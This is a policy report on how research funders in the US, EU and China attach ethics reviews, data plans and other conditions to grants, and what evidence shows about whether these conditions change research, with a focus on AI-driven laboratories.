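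HAI judged the proposals on merit and sent the panel only those it wanted to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, including one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They rated their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. The panel then met to discuss the most worrying projects and decided which teams had to reply. They answered in writing, sometimes committing to specific changes, and the exchange continued until the panel was ready to make a recommendation. HAI made the final decision. The feedback stage takes one to two weeks.

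In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

Some teams had to promise more than others. One large project planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, whose data would train them, and whether software rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room and to test it with diverse groups of students. Another team was developing a sensor that detects stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. The team promised to explain the design's privacy features in every paper it published.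 This commitment was much weaker because a company that copied the sensor could ignore the papers.

### What the Stanford evidence supports

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, heard from 23 projects, and then interviewed 16 people from 15 projects. The results look weaker the more directly a measure concerns the research itself.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
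| Panel raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned | 26 of 35 seed projects |
| Panel required a reply | 10 of 35 seed projects |
| Respondents willing to go through the review again | 100% |
| Respondents who said the review had influenced their project's design | 58% |
| Interviewees who could name a concrete change | 4 of 16 |

Two of the four changes were significant. One engineering team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six more interviewees expected the review to shape their work but were too early in it to say how. Five reported no change. The last said the panel's comments might have mattered if the team had not already collected its data.

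The 58 per cent figure is imprecise because few people answered. The published version (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, in *Ethics and Society Review*) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent. Twelve projects did not answer. With each project counted as one answer, the share would be about 38 per cent if the review influenced none of those twelve and about 72 per cent if it influenced all of them.

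The study also relies on self-report. Researchers who have just received a grant have reason to speak well of the review that released it, and a few had applied partly because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues questioned people only after the review, so they had no baseline, and they had no comparison group. They did not check whether the finished projects kept the researchers' promises. The study is therefore good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review and that a panel notices risks they miss. It is only suggestive evidence that the review affects research, though the four concrete examples are stronger evidence than the percentages.

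Interviewees mostly complained about getting too little guidance. One wanted the panel to say how serious each concern was, and another found the last round of replies "a little bit like busy work". Eleven interviewees accepted that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, but some engineers feared that worry about possible harms would keep people from studying important questions.

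### The scheme since 2021

The review has continued and expanded. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF) that the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in total. Applicants now get a template with common risks and questions. The panel's most frequent concerns were bias, which came up in 80 per cent of HAI projects, and deliberate misuse, which came up in 61 per cent.

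The letter also describes a case close to AI-driven experimentation. A team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the template made the researchers realise that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel urged them to do more. The team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and decided that existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the panel, which began work on a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

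Stanford HAI still uses the scheme. Its *2026 Seed Grants* call, for about 25 awards of up to $75,000, requires a one-page ethics statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. HAI also asks for a final report on findings, impact and publications, but not on whether the team kept its ethics commitments. Bernstein and colleagues had planned to request an update with each annual report, and without those updates HAI may never learn whether the tutoring team kept a teacher in the room.

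### Data management plans

Since 2011, NSF has required applicants to submit a plan of up to two pages explaining how they will store and share their data. *An Analysis of Data Management Plans in University of Illinois National Science Foundation Grant Proposals* (Mischo, Schlembach and O'Donnell, 2014) examined 1,260 of these plans and found no significant difference between funded and unfunded proposals in where applicants intended to store their data. This suggests that reviewers gave little weight to the plans, or at least to that part of them.

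A better test is to look for the data afterwards. Van Tuyl and Whitmire (2016), in *Water, Water, Everywhere*, used the plans as a starting point to look for data from NSF projects at Oregon State University. Most of the projects had not shared their data, and the data they found were often hard to use. This shows poor follow-through, but the funded researchers might have shared even less without the plans.

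A requirement to publish data did no better when nobody followed up. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, a public trustee council funded research in Alaska on condition that the data became public. Couture, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing*, tried to obtain the data from 315 of these projects and succeeded for 26 per cent. Half of the failures came from losing contact with the scientist.

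NSF has now made its rule stricter. For awards made since 22 January 2026, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) replaces the two-page document with an online form and requires researchers to share all data behind a publication when the publication appears. They must justify any exception in the plan. Researchers can also no longer type datasets into their progress reports. The reports now draw on NSF's public repository, so a dataset missing from the repository will be missing from the report too. NIH linked deposits to progress reports in a similar way for papers, with much better results than either data requirement.

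Universities had objected to the form. COGR's *Response for Comment Request* (2025), from an association of more than 220 research institutions, argued that scientists often cannot name their data standards at the start of a project, and that seeking approval for each later change would waste time. This problem would be worse in a self-driving laboratory, whose plan could set rules for logging and sharing data but could not list the data in advance.

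### Questions about sex and gender

For decades many biologists studied only male animals, so doctors knew less about how drugs affect women. In December 2010 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the country's main public funder of medical research, began asking every applicant whether their research design took account of sex or gender. Across 1,459 applications from three rounds, the share answering yes rose from 26 to 48 per cent in a year (Johnson, Sharman and colleagues, 2014, *Does a Change in Health Research Funding Policy Related to the Integration of Sex and Gender Have an Impact?*). By 2019, 83 per cent of applicants said they took account of sex (Haverfield and Tannenbaum, 2021, *A 10-year longitudinal evaluation of science policy interventions to promote sex and gender in health research*).

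Applicants may have learned which answer the funder preferred, so published papers are better evidence of what scientists did. Since January 2016, NIH has required applicants to consider sex in research on people and other vertebrates, and to justify studying only one sex. *A 10-year follow-up study of sex inclusion in the biological sciences* (Woitowich, Beery and Woodruff, 2020) compared papers from 2009 and 2019 in nine fields. The share of studies that included both sexes rose from 28 to 49 per cent, but in eight of the nine fields scientists were no more likely to analyse their results by sex.

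We cannot credit NIH with the whole rise, because many of the papers came from scientists it did not fund, and journals were pressing for the same change. But the pattern is what we would expect when a funder adds a question to its application form. Adding female mice to an experiment is easy to promise and easy for a reviewer to check. A proper comparison of the sexes may need more animals and a different statistical design, and by the time a scientist omits it, the grant review is over.

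### Training in responsible conduct

In the United States, the America COMPETES Act of 2007 also requires a plan, but from the institution rather than the researcher. An institution that applies to NSF must have a plan to train the students and postdoctoral researchers on its grants in responsible conduct, which covers matters such as fabrication, authorship and conflicts of interest. The requirement took effect in 2010, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 extended it to faculty and other senior staff. NSF accepts the institution's attestation that it has a plan and does not prescribe what the training contains.

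Many universities did the minimum. Phillips, Nestor and colleagues (2018), in *America COMPETES at 5 years*, looked for the plans of 108 research-intensive universities and compared them with accepted good practice in research ethics teaching. At 82 per cent of universities, trainees could satisfy the plan with an online course. Only 18 per cent required some face-to-face teaching for every group of trainees, and 1 per cent varied the content by discipline. NSF lets institutions decide how often people repeat the training, and COGR reports that many have chosen every four years.

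Even full training courses in research ethics have a mixed record. *Evaluating the Effects That Existing Instruction on Responsible Conduct of Research Has on Ethical Decision Making* (Antes, Wang and colleagues, 2010) tested 173 trainees before and after courses at 21 institutions. Their decisions in hypothetical cases did not improve overall, and some aspects got worse. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues, 2017) pooled 66 studies and found a moderate average benefit. Such studies mostly measure knowledge or answers to test cases soon after a course, so they do not show whether trained scientists fabricate data less often.

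### A randomised trial of a checklist

Firmer evidence comes from a journal's randomised experiment, though it tested how scientists report their work, not how they carry it out. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal research should contain, such as how the scientists allocated animals to groups. In the IICARus trial, the journal *PLOS ONE* randomly assigned 1,689 submitted manuscripts either to its usual procedure or to one that required a completed ARRIVE checklist.

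*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports that none of the 762 manuscripts the journal eventually accepted, in either group, met the guidelines in full. Authors in the checklist group had filled in the form, but the only item to improve was the description of how the animals were kept, which was adequate in 52 per cent of the control papers and 74 per cent of the checklist papers.

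A checklist that the *Nature* journals introduced for life-science papers in 2013 had more success. Editors used it when they handled revisions. Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?*, looked for four basic safeguards against bias in animal studies, including random allocation and blinding. Before the change, none of 203 papers reported all the safeguards that applied, and afterwards 31 of 181 did. Reporting in similar papers in other journals barely changed. The study was not a randomised trial, and most *Nature* papers still fell short, but the comparison with *PLOS ONE* suggests that a checklist works better when an editor uses it to ask for changes.

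Both journals acted after the experiments were over, when an author could add a missing sentence during review but could no longer randomise the animals. A funder's checklist comes early enough to affect the design, but it records only what applicants promise to do, so it needs a later check as well.

### Promises after the decision

AI conferences show what can happen to authors' promises once reviewers lose influence over the authors. Reviewers at the International Conference on Learning Representations can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched the conference's records for flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, and found later public versions of 446. They compared each later version with the flagged one to see whether the authors had dealt with the concern.

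| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that addressed the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. The study probably misses some effects, because it excluded accepted papers and could not count projects that authors abandoned over a flag. It may also attribute to flags some changes that authors would have made anyway.

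At Stanford, four of the 16 interviewees named a concrete change. That figure and the 17 per cent measure different things, and the Stanford sample is tiny, but they give little reason to expect even an early, well-run review to change most projects. That need not be a failure, since many projects carry little risk. The Stanford organisers thought staff could have given about half the proposals a quick first check instead of sending them to faculty review.

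Teams can also write their statements more carefully when they expect someone to read them. One Stanford engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. A team that expects no reader can reuse the text from its last application. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that ethics approval has already become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers and proposes a second review after the research ends.

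A sensible funder of an AI-driven experiment would therefore have someone outside the team read the risk assessment before releasing the money, make the important promises terms of the award, and check that those terms have been met before a later payment. A reviewer should send back promises that are too vague to check, such as "take safety seriously", whereas "a person will approve each new batch of sequences" is easy to check against a laboratory's records.

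### Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act

Congress has already told NSF to collect such statements. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which PolicyRisk's *Research Ethics* reproduces, gave the agency 24 months to change its instructions so that applicants must address any applicable ethical and societal considerations before NSF makes an award. Applicants may describe any "readily foreseeable or quantifiable" risks to society and how they would reduce them, or state that no such risks are apparent. NSF must evaluate these considerations, taking peer reviewers' input into account, and develop guidance on which risks count.

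Section 10343 is weaker than the Stanford scheme. It does not require a separate panel or an exchange with the applicants, and the considerations affect an award only as far as NSF's director thinks necessary. NSF only has to encourage grantees to update their account of the risks in annual reports. An applicant's statement that there are no apparent risks is much like the negative attestations under the 2026 policy on high-risk biology, but the section does not provide for audits.

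NSF missed the deadline of 9 August 2024. On 27 August, in its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), it asked the public how to carry out the section. It later extended the closing date for responses from 15 November to 13 December. NSF asked which research might cause significant harm and what problems could arise if it changed its review process. It did not commit to acting on the answers and has since archived the page.

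FASEB (2024), a federation of biology societies, suggested training with modules on ethical and social questions, which NSF could require key staff on its grants to take. Given the record of responsible-conduct training, this would probably be the easiest option to adopt and the least likely to change a project. Stanford HAI proposed that NSF ask about possible harms in the part of the application where researchers already describe the benefits to society, and add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels. It thought this might take less time than setting up a separate process like its own.

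Scale is a good reason for that advice. NSF has typically funded around 10,000 proposals a year. If two people read a risk statement for each, as at Stanford, NSF would need 20,000 readings a year, or 10,000 if a first check by staff halved the number. The Stanford panel took about five years to review some 160 proposals. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, the European Union does screen at scale, and has experts examine an ethics checklist that applicants complete.

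There is no public sign that NSF has carried out the main instruction. It postponed the new edition of its grant guide and has instead changed individual rules by notice, including the one on data plans. In June 2026 it released a draft replacement for the whole guide. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists the draft's main changes, which include wider responsible-conduct training and new security rules but no statement of risks to society. The list is selective, so the draft could include a smaller provision on those risks. NSF (2026) plans another 30-day comment period and hopes to issue the guide in early to mid fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

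NSF has done more to support research on the subject, through grant programmes on responsible research and technology, one of which helped pay for the Stanford scheme. But its review criteria still favour proposals that emphasise benefits. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues argued in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that applicants have little incentive to mention possible harm when a funder asks about benefits. In December 2025 the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, published a three-year study of the criteria. According to AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria*, the board recommended making sure that funded research benefits society, including through economic competitiveness and national security. Under such criteria, an applicant who volunteers a serious risk may lose the grant to one who does not, unless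 NSF asks every applicant about risks and gives credit for a good answer.

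## Ethics appraisal and AI guidelines in EU research funding

The European Union already requires some of what Congress told NSF to introduce. Since Horizon Europe began in 2021, applicants whose projects develop or use AI have had to describe the ethical risks and explain how they will reduce them, and what they write can become binding. But the Commission's questions mainly concern people whom software might misjudge or manipulate, so they are less suited to self-driving laboratories.

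### From the self-assessment to the grant agreement

The ethics appraisal starts with a table of yes-or-no questions in the application, covering nine areas that include human participants, personal data, animals, health and safety, and AI. Applicants who answer yes must add a self-assessment that describes the issue, explains how the team will handle it and lists any approvals. According to the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), this text becomes part of the grant agreement and the funder may later check or audit it. A team that writes "a scientist will approve each batch of experiments" may therefore have to keep that promise.

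Ethics experts concentrate on proposals with a realistic chance of funding. Two experts screen each shortlisted proposal and read the full text as well as the self-assessment, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022). Proposals without ethics issues can leave the process at pre-screening, while those involving human embryos or embryonic stem cells go straight to a fuller assessment.

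According to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a presentation on the Horizon rules (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), screeners who find ordinary issues flag the proposal and leave the grant holders to deal with them under national and EU law. The only requirements screeners can add are a later check or an independent ethics adviser or board. Proposals with serious or complex issues, such as covert research or intrusive profiling, go to a panel of at least four outside experts.

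The panel can clear the proposal, ask for more information or attach requirements, but it cannot refuse the proposal. Only a second assessment can declare a project ethically unacceptable, and the Commission holds one only in exceptional cases, when the first panel cannot find suitable requirements. The procedure therefore favours changing a project over rejecting it.

The European Research Council (ERC), the part of Horizon Europe that funds individual scientists' ideas, has a similar process, described in its *Ethics guidance*. Before signing, grant holders receive a report that includes any duty to appoint an adviser or board.

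Experts can also schedule a check or review for later in the project. Breaching the ethics obligations carries the usual Horizon penalties, up to termination and exclusion from EU funding.

### The questions on AI

Horizon applicants answer five questions about AI. The table condenses them and the duties that follow from a yes.

| Question | What a yes requires |
|---|---|
| Does the project develop, deploy or use AI? | An account of the ethics risks, the safeguards against bias and the information that users will receive, plus a detailed risk assessment where relevant |
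| Could the AI stigmatise or discriminate against people? | An explanation of how the team will prevent this |
| Does the AI interact with, replace or influence human decision-making? | An explanation of how humans will keep meaningful control and how affected people will learn of the AI's role |
| Could the AI harm society or the environment, through its intended use or a plausible alternative use? | A justification for using the technology and an assessment of the risks, plus an algorithmic impact or human rights assessment in serious or complex cases |
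| Does the AI raise any other ethical issue? | An explanation of how the team will address it, with a detailed risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks |

Teams that cannot yet identify the risks may instead describe a procedure for detecting and handling them, or explain why they do not need one. Describing a procedure suits AI-driven experiments. The team looking for a plastic-degrading enzyme, for example, could promise that a scientist will check each new batch against a list of hazardous functions before the robot starts.

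Karatzas (2022) explained in a presentation that the scientific evaluators must also assess the AI's technical robustness, which includes accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and a fallback plan. This assessment falls under the "excellence" criterion, so a badly designed system can lower a proposal's score. That gives applicants a reason to think about faults such as a sensor that gives wrong readings.

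The enzyme team would answer yes to the first question and no to the one on discrimination. The question on decision-making is harder because software would replace a scientist's choice of what to test, but the Commission's examples concern matters such as people's health, rights or economic position. Two careful teams could give opposite answers, and only the team that answered yes would have to explain how humans stay in control.

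A tool that could design toxins might fall under "plausible alternative uses". However, Fernandez-Ranada notes that a separate security screening covers research that could lead to biological or chemical weapons. Different reviews therefore cover the answers about AI and the weapons risk, even though both concern the same tool.

The official guide is also out of date. The Commission last revised it in July 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and it still describes the EU's AI Act as a pending proposal. Fernandez-Ranada still cited that version in March 2026, though one slide on AI was marked "Coming up", so new material may follow. Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), the guide for a Horizon partnership that funds innovative small companies, added information on the AI Act in 2023 and again in 2025.

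### How many projects the appraisal changes

The Commission does not appear to have published how many Horizon Europe proposals declare that they use AI, or how many the experts flagged, changed or refused because of it. The best figures come from the previous programme, Horizon 2020, which did not yet have a separate category for AI.

In an analysis of Horizon 2020 ethics reviews from 2016 to 2019, 42 per cent of proposals received clearance, and another 3,546 received conditional clearance. The issues in the conditional group mostly concerned human participants, personal data, work outside the EU, and environment, health and safety. ERC grants had the most requirements, with a median of eight per proposal.

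The experts identified twice as many issues as the applicants did. The gap appeared in every year and funding scheme, and in countries with strong research records as well as weak ones, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some of the additional issues may have been minor, and a separate analysis of 79,670 proposals for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants found only slight differences between applicants and reviewers. Even so, a funder that reads only the proposals whose applicants declare an issue will probably miss many issues. The US policy on high-risk biology relies on random audits to catch false or mistaken negative answers, whereas Horizon's screeners look for issues that shortlisted applicants failed to declare.

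These figures show how often experts asked for something, not how often the research changed. A requirement might oblige a team to redesign an experiment or only to supply a copy of an approval it already had.

### Gender equality plans

The EU's clearest eligibility condition is a gender equality plan, which is unrelated to AI. Since the 2022 calls, public bodies, universities and research organisations from the EU and associated countries have needed one to receive Horizon money, but companies and charities have not. The plan must be a public document signed by the institution's top management, and it must include staff or money to carry it out, yearly data on women and men at the institution, and training. The Commission recommends topics such as recruitment and sexual harassment but leaves the content to the institution.

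The institution attests that it has a plan, which must be in place when it signs the grant agreement. This is easy to check because the plan must be on the institution's website. The condition seems to have led to many new plans. Many universities in central and eastern Europe, where such plans had been uncommon, published their first in 2021 or 2022.

The effect on women's careers is much less certain. Women held about a quarter of the EU's most senior academic posts in 2018, and their share had been rising slowly for years, so a further rise since 2022 would not prove that the plans worked. Changes in recruitment also take many years to affect the number of women professors. A comparison group is hard to find because most European research universities want Horizon money.

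A funder could require an AI plan in the same way. The plan would cover the whole institution, including projects funded from other sources, and the funder could confirm in minutes that it exists. But an AI plan could end up requiring little, like the American plans for responsible-conduct training, which trainees at most universities could satisfy with an online course.

### The AI Act's exemptions for research

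Grant conditions matter more in the EU because the AI Act, its main law on AI, exempts most scientific research. The Act, in force since August 2024, does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers included these exemptions to protect scientific freedom and avoid slowing innovation.

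A university that builds a model to design enzymes, and uses it only for research, therefore has no duties under the Act for that model. If the university uses a general commercial model, the research exemption does not cover it, because the company built it for other purposes too, and the company has duties as the supplier. But the Act's main duties for users concern high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and choosing laboratory experiments is not among the high-risk uses the Act lists.

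Other EU laws still protect people from many of the physical dangers. Directives on worker safety and on the contained use of genetically modified microbes bind privately funded laboratories as well, unlike most American biosafety conditions. A laboratory has to contain a modified microbe whether a scientist or a program chose to make it. But these laws do not require anyone to assess how the program makes its choices or to log them.

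The Horizon self-assessment partly fills that gap, because applicants must answer the AI questions even if they only use a system somebody else built. In its guide, the Commission also says that projects should develop AI to allow human oversight, traceability and auditing. For a self-driving laboratory, this could mean keeping a complete record of what the software chose and why, but the Commission does not specify what a laboratory must log.

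### The Living guidelines

The Commission's most recent advice on AI in research is voluntary. The European Research Area Forum, a group of governments, research organisations and the Commission, first issued guidelines on generative AI in March 2024. The fourth edition, the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), came out in October 2026. In a notice of 16 October, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), the Commission called this edition the most comprehensive update so far and said it adds guidance on agentic AI.

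The guidelines define AI agents as systems that can perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools to achieve goals. Many self-driving laboratories would fit that description. The Commission argues that oversight, accountability and reliability matter more as tools become more autonomous. Researchers and institutions should consider what could go wrong, what is at stake and which safeguards are appropriate, and they remain accountable for the work.

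The third edition, issued by the European Commission in May 2026, advised researchers to report which generative tools they used "substantially". Developing a hypothesis or interpreting data could count as substantial use, but basic help with editing would not. The report could include the tool's name and version, the date, and how the tool affected the research, along with the prompts and outputs where relevant. These details would give an auditor much of what they need to reconstruct an AI-driven experiment. The third edition also advised researchers to discuss the tool's limitations and to keep unpublished or sensitive work out of external systems that might reuse it.

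The main ideas for institutions and funders date from the first edition. Institutions should facilitate the responsible use of generative AI and monitor how their staff develop and use it, according to the University of Barcelona's *Guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*. Funders should support applicants who use generative AI transparently. The fourth edition has one chapter of recommendations for institutions and another for funders.

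The Commission states in the fourth edition that the guidelines are "non-binding" and that their recommendations are "not new requirements". A researcher who ignores the advice on disclosure breaks no grant condition unless the same duty appears elsewhere, for instance in a call or a code of conduct that the grant agreement incorporates. The Commission also states that specific legal or policy requirements take precedence over the guidelines, so it could make disclosure compulsory by copying a few sentences into a call for proposals.

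The copied text would need a broader scope. The guidelines cover generative AI, but many self-driving laboratories choose their next experiment with a statistical model that generates no text or images. A disclosure rule limited to generative AI could require disclosure from a chemist who asked a chatbot for ideas but not from a laboratory whose robot had run a thousand reactions on its own.

### AI and the people who review proposals

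An outside review of AI risks has little value if the reviewer delegates it to a chatbot. The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), issued on 23 March, forbids ERC panel members and remote reviewers from doing this and requires them to evaluate proposals themselves and keep them confidential.

Reviewers may not upload any part of a proposal to an online tool such as ChatGPT. They also may not use an AI summary instead of reading the proposal, even if the model runs on their own computer and the proposal stays confidential. The ERC also bars reviewers from asking AI for a first draft of a review or for points they have missed, because deciding what matters is part of the evaluation. Reviewers may use AI to search for information on a topic, polish their language or translate their comments, as long as they disclose no personal data or proposal text.

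The ERC has little ability to check whether reviewers follow these rules. Its guidelines do not ask reviewers to record their use of AI, and it could not detect a reviewer reading an AI summary on a private laptop. The ban on uploading may be easier to follow than the ban on delegation, because reviewers know when they have uploaded a file but may disagree about when a search for background becomes help with the judgment.

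A recent complaint shows why records would help. A company that had failed to win a Horizon grant for innovative small firms claimed that the experts had delegated their evaluation to AI. When the agency in charge asked the experts, some acknowledged using AI, but only for ancillary tasks. The agency had to rely at least partly on what they told it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found insufficient grounds to pursue the company's case but looked into the general rules, according to the case summary in the Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*.

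The Commission had recently specified that its experts may use outside AI tools only for ancillary tasks and must document that use. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called this an improvement but objected that experts hand over the documentation only after someone complains. She suggested that they provide it without waiting for a complaint (*Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). A rule that let grantees keep their AI logs on file until an auditor asked for them would have the same weakness. A laboratory could go years without noticing that its log was incomplete, and by then nobody could reconstruct the missing entries.

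### The programme from 2028

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €175 billion successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034. The European Parliament and the member states decide the final text. The proposal would open more of the programme to technology with both civil and military uses, whereas research funded by Horizon Europe must focus exclusively on civil applications. That would make the security screening more important for AI tools that could help design weapons. The proposal does not appear to add a separate duty to assess AI that designs or runs experiments, and public debate has focused more on the budget, defence and the link to a new competitiveness fund.

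The Commission also wants to simplify the programme, which makes new AI requirements harder to introduce. Researchers have long complained about the paperwork in EU grants, and a small company may not apply if it needs a consultant to fill in the forms. The Commission has already sought to simplify ethics appraisal. Under Horizon Europe, screening adds few or no requirements to a project with ordinary ethics issues, while ERC projects under Horizon 2020 often received several.

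The case for dropping the old requirements depends on what they achieved. If they mostly produced copies of approvals that universities already held, dropping them saved time and did little harm. But if they made teams deal with problems they had overlooked, the lighter process relies more on applicants, who in the 2016 to 2019 reviews had identified only half as many issues as the experts. The Commission could find out by checking how teams in a sample of flagged projects handled the issues it left to them.

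Simplification could even make one kind of AI condition easier to enforce. The Commission wants to use lump sums more often. These are fixed payments for finished parts of a project, so researchers don't have to report their actual costs. A funder could list the log of an AI-driven experiment among the outputs of one part and withhold that part's payment until it received the log, a penalty small enough to use routinely.

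## Ethics review and integrity rules in Chinese research funding

China's rules on AI ethics explicitly cover scientific research, most of which the EU's AI Act exempts. They apply to universities, hospitals and companies regardless of who pays for the work, and public funders add further penalties. As written, the rules reach further than any American or European grant condition. It is hard to tell how well they work because most of the evidence comes from the bodies that run the system.

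### How funding and regulation join

The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates the national rules on research ethics. It also oversees the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), according to the English translation of NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*. Li (2026), *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*, reports that NSFC supported 58,800 projects in 2025 with 37.07 billion yuan ($5.38 billion).

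Because one ministry fills both roles, a funder's condition often repeats a state rule. NSFC's guide for this year's applicants, *2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南（上册）*, requires research that involves people, animals or other ethical risks to pass any review that the state, the relevant ministry or the institution demands. A grantee who skips the review therefore breaks both a national rule and a grant condition, while a company scientist who does so breaks only the national rule.

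Host institutions carry out most of the duties. Each must sign the integrity pledge, check applications and set up a system for ethics review.

Penalties also apply across funders. NSFC rejects applicants who are currently banned from publicly funded research for an integrity or ethics breach. The ministry keeps a national database of serious misconduct, which officials consult when they award grants, prizes and places in talent programmes, according to Briefly's *China to punish universities that fail to sanction research misconduct*.

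### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting such embryos but carried no serious penalty. Investigators in Guangdong province reported that He had raised the money himself, avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

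If the investigators were right about his funding, a grant condition would have done little to constrain him. The forged approval also showed that a committee's signature offers protection only if someone checks that it is genuine.

The government responded with rules that applied regardless of who funded the research. It planned a national ethics committee in 2019, and implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a crime since March 2021. The Communist Party and the State Council issued general principles on research ethics in 2022. The law firm Han Kun (2023), in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, described the early ethics documents as broad guidance with few provisions that an institution could put into practice. More detailed rules followed in 2023, starting in February with the National Health Commission's *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), which covers medical and life-science research on people.

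### The 2023 ethics review measures

The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, issued by China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies, set out the general rules. They took effect on 1 December 2023 and require review of research that involves people, human samples, personal data or laboratory animals. They also cover research that involves none of these but may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. This last category is broad enough to include many AI-driven experiments, but identifying them depends on the institution's own risk assessment.

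An institution working in areas such as life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a review committee if its research involves ethically sensitive matters. The committee needs at least seven members, including scientists, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and people from outside the institution. It can approve a project, require changes or refuse it, and can later suspend or end an approved project. An institution without a suitable committee must commission another committee to review its research.

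Projects on a national high-risk list need a second review by experts from outside the committee.

| | Ordinary review | Second review for listed activities |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | The institution's own committee | At least five experts, convened by a provincial or central authority |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of members present | Two-thirds of all the experts |
| Usual time limit | 30 days | A further 30 days |
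| Follow-up by the institution's committee | At least every 12 months | At least every six months |
| National registration | The committee, its charter and its working rules | The project's plan and the results of both reviews |

The original list had seven entries. Three concerned biology: creating new species with a major impact on health, values or the environment, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, and altering the genes of human eggs, sperm or early embryos in basic research. One covered clinical studies of brain implants, and the other three concerned AI and related systems.

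Registration could help officials detect forged approvals. An official who doubts an approval can look up the committee on the national platform and, if the project involves a listed activity, the project too. Institutions must report each year on their committees' work and on the progress of listed projects. Such a register could also help a funder find AI-driven experiments that grantees had not disclosed, but the Chinese platform records individual projects only if they involve listed activities, so it would miss most self-driving laboratories.

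### The AI measures of 2026

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of AI-specific rules in August 2025. The final version, issued with nine other departments, is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, according to the Chinese text reproduced by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences. The public announcement came on 3 April. The rules set duties and provide for penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, but they create no new fines. They are less optional than the term "trial guideline" in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) suggests.

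The rules cover AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks, and they build on the 2023 measures. Under those measures, to which the rules refer back, an institution's duty to have an ethics committee depends on whether its research touches on ethically sensitive matters. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a full English translation of the rules, describes the duty more broadly, saying that it applies to every university, research institute and company developing AI. An institution without a committee can use an "ethics review and service centre", but the same centre may not carry out both the first and the second review of a project.

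Applicants must describe the algorithm, data, testing methods and intended use. They must also assess the risks, explain how they will monitor and control them, prepare for emergencies and sign an ethics pledge. Reviewers then consider the balance of risks and benefits, fairness, privacy and transparency. They also consider whether users can control the system and intervene in its basic operation, and whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace every stage. These last two criteria bear directly on self-driving laboratories. The logging criterion goes further than the European Commission's general advice on traceability, but neither specifies which events a laboratory must log.

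An annex lists the AI activities that need a second review:

- developing systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- developing models and applications able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks

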